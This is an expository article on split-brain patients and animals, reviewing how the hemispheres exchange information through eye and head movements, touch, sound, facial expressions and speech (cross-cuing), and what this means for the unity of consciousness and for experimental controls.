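# Cross-cuing in split brains, and whether a shared body can reunite a divided mind

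## What split-brain surgery cuts and what it leaves connected

In split-brain surgery, usually done to control severe epilepsy, a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres joining the two cerebral hemispheres. In some patients the surgeon also cuts smaller connecting bundles. Most patients recover well, behave much as other people do and say that they feel unchanged. Under controlled conditions, however, an experimenter can give information to one hemisphere that the patient cannot put into words but can act on with one hand. Because of this combination, neuropsychologists and philosophers of mind often discuss this small group of patients.

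The two hemispheres still share a body. When one turns the eyes, moves a hand or makes a sound, the other can sense the result, so information passes between them by a route outside the brain. Researchers call this cross-cuing (also spelled cross-cueing). How much information can pass this way matters for explaining what the patients do, and for the harder question of whether a split-brain patient is one subject of experience or two. The same question would arise for a whole-brain emulation (a computer simulation meant to reproduce a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its mental functions) if its halves ran on separate computers and shared one simulated body.

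### The operation and its variants

Seizures usually begin in one hemisphere. In a tonic-clonic seizure, formerly called grand mal, the abnormal electrical activity spreads to the other hemisphere, the body stiffens and then jerks, and the person may lose consciousness. The corpus callosum seemed to be the route the activity took. The philosopher Schechter (2018) explains in her history of the surgery, in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, that surgeons hoped cutting it would keep one hemisphere clear of the seizure and the patient awake and upright.

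The surgeon van Wagenen performed the first of these operations around 1940. The number of operations is uncertain, but the neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen, who reviewed the papers decades later, counted 34 on 28 patients. Akelaitis, the neurologist who examined the patients afterwards, found very little wrong with them. By 1949 a neurophysiologist could joke that the only function anyone had demonstrated for the corpus callosum was spreading seizures. Schechter thinks van Wagenen probably did not cut the whole corpus callosum. She also blames the tests, which did not test one hemisphere at a time.

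The idea came from work on animals in the 1950s. Roger Sperry, who later won a Nobel Prize partly for this research, and his colleague Ronald Myers cut both the corpus callosum and the optic chiasm, where some fibres from each eye cross to the other side of the brain. Each eye then sent signals only to the hemisphere on its own side. An animal could learn to pick circles over crosses with one eye open and crosses over circles with the other, and neither habit interfered with the other.

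Human split-brain surgery resumed in 1962, when the surgeon Vogel operated on Bill Jenkins. Bogen and Michael Gazzaniga, then Sperry's graduate student, arranged for a psychologist to give Jenkins standard intelligence tests, including one in which the subject arranges coloured blocks to match a pattern. Working with both hands, Jenkins scored zero. Bogen then asked him to use one hand at a time, and with his left hand alone he copied a pattern and did the next one quickly. The psychologist objected that subjects were supposed to use both hands, and went back to the standard procedure. He was measuring the abilities of Jenkins as a whole person, while Bogen and Gazzaniga were measuring those of his right hemisphere.

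Most of what researchers know comes from three groups of patients. Vogel's patients of the 1960s, the West Coast series, underwent commissurotomy, which cuts commissures, the nerve bundles that cross the midline and join matching areas on the two sides of the brain. Schechter lists four that were cut: the corpus callosum and the anterior, posterior and hippocampal commissures. In the Midwest series, Rayport performed full callosotomy, which cuts the whole corpus callosum and the hippocampal commissure but spares the anterior and posterior commissures. Wilson operated on the third and largest group, the East Coast series, in the 1970s. He cut the whole corpus callosum at first and later, in many patients, only part of it. Surgeons had found that the operation still reduced seizures substantially, with fewer side effects, if they left the rear portion, the splenium, in place. Adults in the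 United States now receive at most the partial operation, though surgeons there still sometimes perform the full one on children.

These anatomical details matter because a small remaining connection can preserve a lot of function. Sperry (1977), in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*, estimated that the human corpus callosum has over 200 million fibres. But he reported that in animals, a one-centimetre strand at the back of the callosum, or an intact anterior commissure, was enough for the kinds of perceptual integration that fail after a complete cut. A patient who keeps the anterior commissure may therefore have a channel between the hemispheres that a West Coast patient lacks.

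No version of the surgery separates the hemispheres completely. The structures beneath the cortex remain whole in every patient (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, *Split-Brain*, 2020). They include the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that combines visual information from both sides and sends it back to both. Sperry noticed that an emotional reaction in one hemisphere spread rather promptly to the other, and he presumed that the brain stem carried it. Patients also differ from one another, partly because of brain injuries that preceded the surgery, but nobody fully understands why. One much-studied patient, N.G., has always shown less division between her hemispheres than most, and Schechter excludes her when arguing that some split-brain patients have two minds.

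### Why each hemisphere receives half of the scene

When a person fixes their gaze on a point, light from everything to its left falls on the right half of each retina, and the nerve fibres from both right halves run to the right hemisphere. Information from the right side reaches the left hemisphere in the same way. Each eye therefore supplies both hemispheres, but each hemisphere receives only the opposite half of the visual field. In an intact brain this hardly matters, because the corpus callosum immediately passes each half of the scene to the other hemisphere.

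An eye patch could limit what Sperry's animals saw to one hemisphere because their optic chiasms had been cut. Surgeons have no reason to cut the chiasm when treating epilepsy, so a patch doesn't work for human patients. Experimenters instead flash a word or picture to one side of a screen while the patient looks at a mark in the centre, too briefly for the eyes to turn towards it. This is a form of lateralised presentation, which means showing or handing something to a subject so that only one hemisphere receives detailed information about it.

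Fine touch, which lets a person recognise a key by feeling it, also runs from each hand to the opposite hemisphere. Each ear sends signals to both hemispheres, but more strongly to the opposite one. Experimenters therefore play different speech to the two ears at once, which makes each hemisphere suppress the signal from the ear on its own side. But each nostril sends smell signals mainly to the hemisphere on its own side.

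Control of movement is also crossed, so each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand. The crossing is strictest for the hand and fingers. Both hemispheres help move each upper arm, which makes it harder to interpret any test in which the patient only has to point.

Speech, by contrast, comes from the left hemisphere in most people, and in many split-brain patients the right hemisphere cannot produce it at all. But the right hemisphere does understand a good deal of language. Sperry describes a test by his colleague Eran Zaidel, who mounted a small screen on a contact lens so that only one half of the visual field stayed open however the eye moved. On a standard vocabulary test, in which the subject hears a word and picks the matching picture, the right hemispheres of two patients scored at mental ages of eleven and sixteen, two years below the left. An experimenter can therefore give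 spoken instructions and expect the right hemisphere to process them, even though any spoken answer will almost certainly come from the left.

### The dollar sign and the question mark

An experiment that Sperry described in 1968, and that Schechter retells, illustrates how these facts fit together. The patient looks at the centre of a screen. A dollar sign appears to the left of centre and a question mark to the right at the same moment, and then the screen goes blank.

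When the experimenter asks what he saw, the patient says he saw a question mark on the right. Asked about the left side, he says he saw nothing there, or that he does not know. The experimenter asks him to close his eyes, puts a pencil in his left hand and asks him to draw what he saw. The left hand draws a dollar sign. The patient's eyes are still closed when the experimenter asks what he drew, and he replies, in Sperry's words, "without hesitation" that it was the question mark. Then he opens his eyes, looks at the paper and says it is a dollar sign.

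The dollar sign reached only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but does not produce speech in this patient. The question mark reached only the left hemisphere, which produces his speech. While his eyes were shut, the left hemisphere had no access to what the left hand had drawn or to the intention behind it, so he named the question mark, the only symbol that hemisphere had received. When he opened his eyes, both hemispheres received the dollar sign from the paper. Information about it had travelled from the screen to the right hemisphere, down to the left hand, onto the paper, back through the eyes to the left hemisphere, and from there into speech.

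In a second version of the story, the right hemisphere *saw* the dollar sign and *knew* what it had drawn but could not say so, while the left hemisphere guessed wrongly and was surprised. The observations fit both versions. Schechter sets them side by side because the first is uncontroversial, while philosophers and neuropsychologists have argued over the second since the 1960s.

Division also appears when the patient has to combine two pieces of information. In a summary of her book, also titled *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, Schechter describes a patient who looks at a screen while the word KEY flashes on the left and RING on the right. When he then chooses among pictures, his right hand points to a ring and his left hand to a key. Neither hand picks out the key ring, an option that anyone who had read both words together would have had in mind.

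### Divided in the laboratory, ordinary at home

Outside such experiments, the patients are hard to tell from anyone else. In the weeks after surgery, a patient may be mute for a time or complain that her left hand does things she does not want. Some oddities persist. The left hand may undo buttons the patient is trying to fasten, or take goods from a supermarket shelf that she does not intend to buy. But most patients report that they are doing well, and their families and friends agree. Bogen called this their "social ordinariness". The evidence for it is weaker than the laboratory evidence because, as de Haan and colleagues note, nobody has systematically observed in much detail how the patients behave outside experiments.

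The dollar-sign result is also less clear-cut than it seems. Several groups have found that split-brain patients can report the presence and location of a stimulus anywhere in the visual field, using either hand or even speech. De Haan and colleagues infer that a patient who told an early experimenter he saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that he could not identify or name what appeared there. On this reading, the classic result shows a failure to identify the object, and the patient's speech may not have been entirely cut off from the left side of the scene.

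Split-brain patients still cook, dress, converse and cross the street with both hemispheres working together, even though the hemispheres cannot combine a pair of short words. Researchers have four possible explanations.

Common input means that both hemispheres receive the same information from the same scene or object, without either signalling to the other. For example, when a patient looks around a kitchen for a minute, nearly everything in it falls at some point in each half of the visual field. Cross-cuing means that one hemisphere passes information to the other through a movement, sound or mark that the other can sense. The drawing of the dollar sign served as such a mark once the patient opened his eyes. Ipsilateral motor control means that a hemisphere controls the hand or arm on its own side of the body. The left hemisphere, for example, could then move the left arm to an answer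 that the right hemisphere does not have. Subcortical transfer means that information passes between the hemispheres through the deeper structures that the surgery leaves intact.

A single action may depend on several of these mechanisms. Subcortical transfer connects the hemispheres inside the skull, cross-cuing connects them through muscles and sense organs, and common input requires no connection between them.

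### Two kinds of unity

Calling a split-brain patient "unified" can mean two things. One is behavioural unity, the coordinated action and speech expected of a single agent. Someone has it if her hands work together, her words fit her actions and her plans take account of what she has just learned.

Experiential unity means that all the experiences present belong together in one subject's consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* gives the example of Mary, who is driving her car. She feels the warmth of the steering wheel, hears a song on the radio and thinks that it is a good day. These experiences are different but seem to be parts of one whole, and one person has them all.

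Behavioural unity and experiential unity ordinarily go together, and people infer the second from the first. Schechter gives an example of how they could separate. Someone exchanges emails with a company's customer service branch without knowing who is answering. If each reply takes account of all the earlier messages, a single employee may be writing them, but several employees who forward every message to one another could produce exactly the same replies. The branch would have behavioural unity in either case. In the second case it would lack experiential unity, because one employee's experience of reading a message does not become part of a colleague's consciousness when she forwards it.

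Some philosophers, including Tim Bayne and David Chalmers, think that a split-brain patient's experiences remain unified even though the information in them is not all available together for reasoning, action and report. On this view, the dollar sign and the question mark would both be part of one consciousness, but no single response could draw on both. The paper *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* argues against this view, holding that if the patients are single subjects at all, some of them have experiences that are not unified.

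De Haan and colleagues find the same difficulty in the experimental record. In some studies, a patient's accuracy depended strongly on which half of the visual field the picture appeared in, but hardly at all on whether he answered with his left hand, his right hand or his voice. Perception seemed to be split even though control of responses seemed unified. Two agents who coordinate their actions could produce this pattern, but so could a single agent who controls the whole body and whose experience is not integrated, like a film whose sound is out of sync with its images.

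## Eye and head movements as a cue to position

A split-brain monkey with its left eye covered can still pick up food with either hand. If the surgeon has cut the optic chiasm as well as the corpus callosum, the right eye sends signals only to the right hemisphere. That hemisphere controls the left hand, so it can guide that hand to the food. The right hand's success is harder to explain, because the left hemisphere, which mainly controls it, receives no signals from the open eye.

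### How looking serves as pointing

Gazzaniga (1969), in *Cross-Cuing Mechanisms and Ipsilateral Eye-Hand Control in Split-Brain Monkeys*, proposed that the monkey's own posture could supply the missing information. When a light comes on to the monkey's left, its image reaches the right hemisphere, which turns the eyes, and usually the head and neck, until the monkey faces the light. Muscles and joints send the brain signals about their own position (proprioception), and on Gazzaniga's account both hemispheres register the new position of the eyes, head and neck. The left hemisphere has received no image of the light, but it can use the direction the monkey is facing to guide the right hand to the light.

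This cue works without either hemisphere signaling on purpose, because a monkey tends to look at what it is about to reach for. But it conveys only direction, so the other hemisphere can't tell from the angle of the neck whether the light was red or green.

### Gazzaniga's earlier view

Gazzaniga had explained the same ability differently five years earlier, in *Cerebral Mechanisms Involved in Ipsilateral Eye-Hand Use in Split-Brain Monkeys* (1964). He trained split-brain monkeys to push the correct one of two patterns, with one eye open and one hand free, until they were right 90% of the time over 80 trials. Then he made them switch hands. Monkeys that had learned with the hand on the same side as the open eye could nearly always do the task immediately with the other hand. Monkeys that had learned with the opposite hand first showed no benefit on average, and often took longer to reach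 the 90% standard with the second hand than with the first.

Yet these monkeys had no major trouble reaching for food with either hand. Gazzaniga thought the contrast might explain why laboratories disagreed about the same-side arm. Those that tested reaching for food had found no deficit, while those that made the animal choose between two patterns had found one. He was less sure why the choice should be harder. One suggestion was that two objects in view prompt two competing movements. Another possible reason, based on the orienting loop, is that a monkey comparing two patterns looks at both, so the direction of its gaze is a poor guide to which one it should push.

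In 1964 he still thought that motor centres in the seeing hemisphere started the same-side arm in roughly the right direction, and that the hemisphere that normally controls the arm finished the movement using feedback from the arm itself. Experiments he published in 1966, and summarised in the 1969 paper, made him doubt this. Monkeys with severe damage to the frontal and parietal lobes of one hemisphere could still use that hemisphere to guide the same-side hand accurately. If nerve fibres running directly from that hemisphere's cortex to the spinal cord had been steering the arm, the damage should have disrupted its control. Monkeys also kept the ability after a surgeon extended the midline cut down to the medulla, the lowest part of the brain stem, which was evidence against signals crossing deeper in the brain.

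Unless some animals had both operations, each group could have relied on the pathway that the surgeon had damaged in the other group. The 1966 results made it less likely that either pathway was the main explanation, but they did not rule out a combination of the two.

### Ten levers and a bolted head

Gazzaniga's 1969 experiment, on seven macaques, instead tested the question by stopping the head from turning. In four of the monkeys, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the anterior and hippocampal commissures and the optic chiasm. The three controls were an unoperated monkey, one with a cut callosum and an intact chiasm, and one with a cut chiasm and a callosum that was intact apart from a small lesion. In all three controls, visual information could still reach both hemispheres.

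Each monkey faced a row of ten levers, each with its own light, stretching from 38 degrees left of centre to 38 degrees right. When the monkey pressed a starting lever, one of the lights came on at random. Pressing the lever beside it earned grape juice, delivered through a tube at the mouth so that the animal did not have to reach for it. The levers were only a centimetre wide and had solid dividers between them, so the monkey had to control its fingers individually.

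Four steel screws in the monkey's skull held a light aluminium hat, which Gazzaniga fastened to the ball-and-socket joint of a camera mount. The monkey could turn its head freely when the joint was loose, but could move only its eyes when he tightened it.

Each animal used one hand throughout. A monkey that used its right hand was usually tested with both eyes open, then only the left, then only the right, each time with the head first free and then held. The left hemisphere controlled the hand. It also received the light when only the left eye was open, but the right hemisphere received the light when only the right eye was open.

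*Split-Brain Monkeys* (Brinkman, 1974) explains that cutting the chiasm also severs the fibres from the inner half of each retina. The left eye can then see only the right half of the scene, and the right eye only the left half. To find a light in the blind half, the monkey has to move its eyes or head.

The controls pressed the levers accurately with every pairing of eye and hand, whether or not the mount held their heads still, except that the monkey with the cut chiasm did worse in the blind half of each eye. Gazzaniga attributed this to its eyesight. The split-brain monkeys were also accurate with both eyes open, after little or no practice, and had only minor difficulties when he fixed their heads.

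With the left eye open and the right hand working, the split-brain monkeys remained good at reaching for lights in the half they could see, even with the head held. For lights in the blind half, a monkey with its head free scanned the panel until it saw the lit lever, turned towards it and pressed it. Holding the head made these responses less accurate, but monkeys given extra trials improved. They scanned with their eyes alone and kept them fixed on the light until the hand reached it.

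The right eye with the right hand was the hardest pairing. With the head free, responses were fairly good in the seeing half and worse in the blind half, where they improved greatly with practice. With the head held, accuracy dropped sharply in both halves, then improved in both with practice, though the monkeys took longer to respond and became agitated.

Results from the half of the scene that the animal could see are the most informative, because it did not have to search there. Fixing the head hardly affected the hand controlled by the hemisphere that received the light, but it severely affected the other hand. Gazzaniga argued that this counts against the seeing hemisphere directly controlling the arm on its own side, because direct control would not explain why fixing the head mattered. Performance recovered with practice, which he took as a sign that the other hemisphere had begun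 to use eye position, the only cue still available.

The size of these effects is unknown. Gazzaniga plotted the scores but left the graphs out of the paper and offered to send them to readers. The text gives no percentages, so readers cannot tell how far practice closed the gap or how much the four animals differed.

### The clumsy fingers

The monkeys moved the same-side arm reasonably well, but even when the hand reached the right place, they groped with their fingers spread wide, as if they could not see. They could press a lever between the dividers only with effort and usually some practice. With the opposite-side hand, they struck the levers crisply.

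The orienting loop can explain this. The hemisphere controlling the fingers has the lever's direction but no image of it, so the hand has to cover the last centimetre by touch. But Brinkman's thesis starts from a rival hypothesis, based on the anatomy of the pathways from the brain to the spinal cord, that predicts much the same clumsiness. On this view, each hemisphere fully controls the arm, hand and fingers on the opposite side, but on its own side it controls mainly the upper arm and movements of the whole limb. The hemisphere that sees the lever could then bring the same-side arm to it without help from the other hemisphere and fail only with the fingers.

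The spread fingers therefore do not favour either account. The effect of fixing the head favours Gazzaniga's, but the brain-stem pathways that Brinkman associates with the upper arm also help to coordinate the limb with the rest of the body, and fixing the head might interfere with that coordination too.

Gazzaniga claimed that cross-cuing was enough to explain the earlier reports of same-side control in cats, monkeys and humans, except for one or two specific tests in people. Those tests required patients to move individual fingers, and head or eye position cannot indicate which finger to bend. The patients never regained this ability. He also set aside a chimpanzee study that did not fit, arguing that the animals had probably been learning to tell things apart by touch.

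### Holding the eyes still as well

The monkeys could still move their eyes when the mount held their heads, and Gazzaniga thought this would be difficult to prevent. People can follow an instruction to keep looking at one spot, so Gazzaniga (1969), in *Eye Position and Visual Motor Coordination*, repeated the test with two split-brain patients, L.B. and N.G., and one person with an intact brain.

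Each subject sat in a dark room about 60 centimetres from a panel of ten buttons, with the head in a holder and the teeth on a bite board. Electrodes recorded eye position. Once the subject was looking steadily at a small central light, one of the buttons lit up for a tenth of a second in the left half of the visual field, so that only the right hemisphere received the flash. The subject then had to touch that button with the right hand, which started from a position largely out of sight. In one condition the subject first looked towards the button, and in the other kept looking at the central light throughout.

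The person with an intact brain did well in both conditions. The patients were accurate when they could move their eyes. When they had to keep their eyes still, the left hand could still find the button, but the right hand's accuracy was low and its movements were extremely awkward. Each score is based on at least 10 trials, and usually 20 or more, which is not many for ten possible positions.

These results also help to show what the cue is. The left hemisphere might detect the position of the eyes from signals in the eye muscles, or it might receive a copy of the command that moved them, if such a copy can cross between the hemispheres. Alternatively, the right hemisphere's plan for reaching the button might cross. But that plan existed even when the eyes stayed still, since the left hand reached the correct place. If the plan, or a copy of the command to the hand, had crossed, the right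 hand should have succeeded too.

The remaining possibility is a copy of the command to the eyes. Gazzaniga argued that only a hemisphere that is actively moving the eyes has such a copy, so the left hemisphere had to rely on signals from the eye muscles. His experiment could not test this step, because in the condition where the patients failed, their eyes did not move, so there was no command to copy.

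The failure when the eyes were still also conflicts with later findings, reviewed by de Haan and colleagues, that some patients could report a location with either hand. Information about location may also cross through the midbrain, which would make eye movements helpful but not always necessary.

### N.G. points with her chin

N.G. also gave a cue that looks deliberate. *Split-brain syndrome and extended perceptual consciousness* (Downey, 2017) quotes Bogen's account of a test in which she had been pointing quickly to her choices with her hand. Partway through, she began to pause before each choice and move her head until her chin pointed at an item, and then her hand pointed to the same item. When the examiners asked her to keep her head still, she went back to pointing quickly with her right hand.

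The monkeys turned their heads to see the lights, but N.G. seems to have added her head movement as an extra step before responding. Downey considers it deliberate because N.G. paused for it and could stop as soon as she was asked. Bogen, as Downey quotes him, does not say whether her answers were more accurate while she used her chin. His account shows that she made a movement that could have conveyed a position and that her hand followed it, but not that her left hemisphere needed it.

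Downey also cites the monkey experiment as a case of animals that compensated for the surgery by moving their heads and lost the ability once they could not move them. They did lose it at first, but Downey leaves out that they recovered it with practice.

### Turning to look also shows both hemispheres the same thing

Eye movements can bring the hemispheres into agreement in a second, much simpler way, through common input. Suppose a patient is looking at a clock on the wall and there is a cup on a shelf to the left of it. Only the right hemisphere receives the image of the cup. If the patient then looks at a point to the left of the cup, the cup falls in the right half of the visual field and the left hemisphere receives its image directly. The left hemisphere does not have to work anything out from the position of the eyes, and it receives the cup's shape and colour as well as its location,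 so the patient can name it.

With a positional cue, the eye or head movement itself carries the information, whereas common input comes from the scene, and the movement only changes which part of it each hemisphere receives.

Gazzaniga's experiments separated movement as a cue to the light's position from movement that lets the other hemisphere see the light. In a monkey with a cut chiasm and one eye covered, no eye or head movement can bring the light to the other hemisphere. With both eyes open, however, scanning the panel can show the light to each hemisphere in turn, which probably helps to explain why the split-brain monkeys did so well in that condition. In the human experiment, the flash ended before the eyes began to move, so a patient who looked towards the button found it dark. The left hemisphere could learn where the eyes had moved but could not see the flash.

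Outside the laboratory, most things stay in view for longer than a tenth of a second. The psychologist Marcel Kinsbourne called the absence of the corpus callosum "biologically trivial", because small adjustments in orientation give both sides of the brain the same information even without cross-cuing. Downey quotes this remark from the philosopher Susan Hurley, who used it in an argument about whether movements of the body could help unify consciousness.

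Eye and head movements are a plausible explanation of why patients manage so well at home, but only for things that stay in view. Turning the head gives the left hemisphere a new look at an object without transferring what the right hemisphere has already received. It therefore cannot recover a flash that has ended, or show the left hemisphere an object that the left hand is holding out of sight.

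Zaidel (1973) developed a contact lens that lets a patient scan a picture freely while only one hemisphere receives it. The other hemisphere can still register where the eyes point, so a patient who points to an answer with the hand on the same side as the hemisphere that receives the picture may be using eye position to find it.

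## Touch, sound, facial expression and speech as signals

Turning the eyes or head can reveal where an object is, but naming it requires knowing what it is. Gazzaniga reported in *The Split Brain in Man* (1967) that a patient holding a pencil in the left hand behind a screen might call it a can opener or a cigarette lighter. He thought these guesses came from the left hemisphere, which might be using indirect clues to identify the object. The right hemisphere can improve the guess by producing a better clue.

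### Touch

Each hemisphere receives fine touch from the opposite hand and some crude input from the hand on its own side. Gazzaniga found that the crude input usually conveyed only that something was touching the skin, and roughly where. When the left hand held a pencil, the left hemisphere might therefore register that the hand was holding something, but not the object's shape or texture. Yet for a considerable period after the operation, patients generally said that there was nothing in the left hand.

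The right hemisphere can move the left fingers to change the weak signal that the left hemisphere receives from that hand. If the fingers press a pencil's point hard into the skin, the left hemisphere may receive a signal that the object is sharp, because pain reaches both hemispheres more readily than fine touch does. That rules out a spoon or a marble, but not a nail or a pin, which would feel much the same.

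Tracing letters could convey much more. If a finger of the left hand draws a letter on the back of the right hand, the ordinary pathway for fine touch carries the shape to the left hemisphere. A few letters could then give the whole name, if the right hemisphere can spell it. Some right hemispheres can spell a little. Gazzaniga's most adept patient arranged plastic letters with his left hand, out of sight, into words such as "cup" and "love", but then could not say which word he had just spelled. Another of the four patients Gazzaniga had studied closely showed little or no language in the right hemisphere, so tracing letters would not have helped.

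A split-brain patient can also pass information between the hemispheres by touching the left hand with the right. If the right hand reaches the object the left is holding, the left hemisphere feels it directly, which is common input. If the right hand feels only the shape of the left hand's grip, that shape is a cue that gives some information about the object's size and outline.

### Sound

Both hemispheres hear almost any sound a patient makes. If the left hand strikes an ashtray on the table, the left hemisphere learns from the sound that the object is hard, perhaps that it is made of glass or metal, and roughly how heavy it is. The right hemisphere already has this information from touch.

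Sound can identify an object to the left hemisphere only if the object makes a distinctive noise. A sponge makes almost no noise, and a picture on a screen cannot be struck. The patient could still tap the table to indicate a number, but the left hemisphere would have to interpret the taps as a count.

### The frown after a wrong guess

The best-known cue emerged in Gazzaniga's tests of whether the right hemisphere could name a colour. He flashed a red or green light to the right hemisphere and asked the patient which it was. At first the patient did no better than chance, as expected if only the left hemisphere could speak. After a few trials, the score improved whenever the examiner allowed a second guess.

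If the patient guessed correctly, he kept his answer. If the light was red and he said "green", he would frown, shake his head and say, "Oh no, I meant red." Gazzaniga proposed that the right hemisphere saw the red light, heard the wrong answer, and produced the frown and head shake, which the left hemisphere took as a sign to change the answer. Gazzaniga does not specify which sense the left hemisphere used, but it presumably felt the face and neck muscles move.

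The frown showed only that the guess was wrong. With two possible colours, that was enough to identify the right one, but with ten it would have left nine. The cue also depended on the patient answering aloud first, because the right hemisphere had to hear the guess before it could react. Scoring only first guesses would therefore remove the cue's effect.

If the examiner offered a second guess only after a mistake, the patient would know from the offer that he had been wrong. The article gives no scores and does not describe how the examiner decided when to allow another guess. But the patient frowned before he corrected himself, which makes Gazzaniga's explanation plausible. To test it, an examiner could offer a second guess after every answer, right or wrong.

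Gazzaniga told the story as a warning. He thought the right hemisphere might produce a few simple exclamations, especially under emotional stress, but that anyone who claimed to have shown it could speak would first have to rule out cross-cuing. An examiner who recorded only the final answers in the colour test would have concluded that the right hemisphere could name red and green.

The right hemisphere can respond emotionally to pictures as well as to wrong answers. In *Self recognition and social awareness in the deconnected minor hemisphere*, Sperry, Zaidel and Zaidel (1979) used the contact-lens system to show one hemisphere sets of four to nine pictures. The sets mixed unfamiliar items with pictures of the patient, relatives, pets, belongings and public figures. From how two patients chose pictures by hand and reacted emotionally, the researchers concluded that the right hemisphere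 was roughly as aware of self and other people as the left.

If the right hemisphere recognises a relative in a picture and the patient smiles, the left hemisphere could infer from the smile that the picture was pleasant or familiar, but not who was in it. The smile is also hard to interpret as evidence of cross-cuing, because the emotion may have spread to the left hemisphere through the brain stem, as Sperry proposed.

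### Spoken instructions and copied gestures

The left hemisphere can send much richer cues because it can speak. Both hemispheres hear what it says, so a patient who talks through a task gives the right hemisphere a running description of it.

Gazzaniga showed that the right hemisphere could act on descriptions as well as names. Patients reached with the left hand into a bag of objects they could not see. When asked for the fruit monkeys like best, they pulled out a banana from among several plastic fruits. When told only that Sunkist sells a lot of them, they found an orange. But when Gazzaniga placed pieces of fruit in their left hand moments later, they could name them no better than chance. The examiner supplied the words in these tests, but a patient who said "now the banana" aloud would give the right hemisphere much the same help.

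The right hemisphere does not understand everything the left can say. In Gazzaniga's patients, it responded to printed nouns such as "pencil" but not to simple printed instructions such as "smile" or "frown", and it could not point to a picture that matched a printed verb. His ongoing studies at the time suggested that it had very little grammar. These tests used print, so they may underestimate how well the right hemisphere understands speech, but they suggest that naming an object would work better as a spoken cue than describing an action.

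*Orchestras Without a Conductor*, the Association for Psychological Science's report on a lecture that Gazzaniga gave at its 25th annual convention, describes how researchers asked a patient called D.R. to make hand signs, including a hitchhiker's thumb and an "A-OK". Her right hand made them easily, but her left hand struggled. Gazzaniga and his colleagues eventually realised that the left hand succeeded only by copying the right, and it failed completely when she closed her eyes. The left hemisphere had understood the request and moved the right hand, and the right hemisphere could then see the sign and reproduce it. This visual cue conveys the shape of the hand without requiring the right hemisphere to understand the instruction.

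Alternatively, D.R.'s left hemisphere may have moved the left hand itself, with some difficulty, and needed to see that hand because it receives so little feeling from it. Closing her eyes would have disrupted this too. Hiding only the right hand would distinguish the two explanations, because D.R. could then watch her left hand but would have nothing to copy.

### What the wrong answers reveal

A correct answer reached by cross-cuing does not show how much information crossed between the hemispheres. In a second case from the same lecture, researchers flashed the word "Texas" to the right hemisphere of a patient called J.W., who could not read it back. Asked to draw a symbol of what he had seen, he sketched a cowboy hat, and eventually he said "Texas". APS reports that J.W. "recalled" the word, but on the usual account his left hemisphere never received it and instead inferred it from the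 drawing of the hat. APS compares this to the game of twenty questions.

A cowboy hat could suggest a rodeo or a Western, so J.W. may have had other clues to the word. His right hemisphere might have reacted to each candidate word as it came up, as in the colour test. Researchers also came to think that his right hemisphere had gained some control of speech, so it could have supplied the word that way.

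Mistakes are often more informative than correct answers. In his 1990 account of cross-cuing, Bogen described three patients who answered wrongly. One of them, L.B., saw a tree, made a triangle with his hands and said "teepee". A triangle is a reasonable outline of a tree but a better one of a teepee. If the picture reached only his right hemisphere, his left hemisphere apparently received just the outline and supplied an object to fit it. Had the left hemisphere received the picture itself, or the idea of a tree, it would have had no reason to say "teepee".

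C.C. gave wrong names that were related to the right ones. This also suggests that the left hemisphere was inferring an answer from incomplete information, though here the information seems to have been about the kind of object. It need not have come from a movement, because a vague sense of what an object means would produce similar mistakes if it can pass through the deeper structures of the brain. R.M. kept saying "pencil", which is harder to interpret. He may have received no useful clue and returned to a familiar guess, or he may have received one and kept interpreting it in the same way.

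L.B.'s teepee gesture shows most clearly that a cue does not copy an experience. The gesture conveyed one property of the tree, and his left hemisphere had to combine it with general knowledge about triangular things. The same gesture would have worked if he had known that the picture showed either a tree or a ball. A cue that conveys little information can therefore seem to convey more when the person knows the possible answers in advance.

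Johnson (1980), in *Interhemispheric Visual Communication in Human Commissurotomy Subjects*, found a pattern consistent with this in patients who had undergone surgery 10 to 15 years earlier. How well they could name things shown on the left varied with the patient, the kind of stimulus and the number of possible stimuli. That number should matter if the left hemisphere is choosing among candidates, but it could matter for the same reason if weak information were crossing inside the brain.

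### Cues that become harder to see

An examiner can easily notice a frown, a head shake or a hand that draws a triangle. But patients live with the surgery for decades, and some have taken part in experiments for many years, so they have time to develop subtler cues. Gazzaniga warned in 1967 that cross-cuing could become extremely refined. In his 2013 review *Shifting Gears*, he gave "self-cueing" an important role in how separate brain systems produce unified goals. He uses the term more broadly than cross-cuing, to include exchanges within an intact brain.

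In *Unifying control over the body*, a 2018 letter, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues argued that practice can make cross-cuing movements very small. They were responding to Pinto, de Haan and colleagues, who had described cross-cuing as a matter of "behavioural tricks" such as touching one hand with the other. Volz and colleagues thought this might describe a patient tested soon after surgery, but Pinto's patients had had surgery many years earlier. By then, a slight movement of the eyes or facial muscles, even one no observer could see, might be enough to signal to the other hemisphere where something was.

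They reasoned that patients have a strong incentive to learn this. Someone who is walking or driving has to quickly avoid an obstacle that appears on one side, whichever hemisphere detects it first. They expected small movements to convey location much more easily than identity, because distinguishing a cup from a key takes a far more complex code than distinguishing left from right. In the disputed experiment, the patient could use his right hand or his voice to report where something had appeared on the left, but not what it was.

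That result fits their proposal, but Volz and colleagues acknowledge that information crossing through the midbrain could also explain it. They offered the tiny movements as a possibility and suggested looking for them by recording the eyes and muscles throughout a test. Without such recordings, researchers could easily attribute any unexpected success to a cue that nobody noticed.

Some cues may not involve visible movement. L.B. said he counted silently until one number stood out, and it is unclear whether the signal travelled through slight muscle activity or inside the brain. Downey treats passing information in these ways as a learned skill that can unify the patient's experience, a much stronger claim than that patients get better at guessing.

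### Blocking the cues

Testing these patients takes specialised methods. Schechter quotes Zaidel and colleagues, who wrote in 1990 that experienced split-brain researchers were often surprised to see competent neuropsychologists fail at first to test the patients properly. A screen in front of the hands, for example, hides the left hand from the patient, but the patient can still hear it strike the table or use it to touch the right hand.

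An examiner can weaken almost every cue from the right hemisphere by using a large set of unpredictable objects and counting only the first answer. A frown then comes too late to change the answer, and a rough outline fits too many objects. Volz and colleagues argue that researchers must rule out cross-cuing whenever a patient chooses between two answers or from a short list. Large sets do less to block spoken cues from the left hemisphere, because a name can pick out one object from hundreds.

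Volz and colleagues object to calling cross-cuing a form of cheating, because it lets the hemispheres share information without a direct neural connection and improves patients' lives. A well-controlled test removes the usual cues, so it measures what the hemispheres share without them, which may be much less than they share at home.

The controls in the table follow from how each cue works. Some are standard practice, while others are precautions that an examiner could add.

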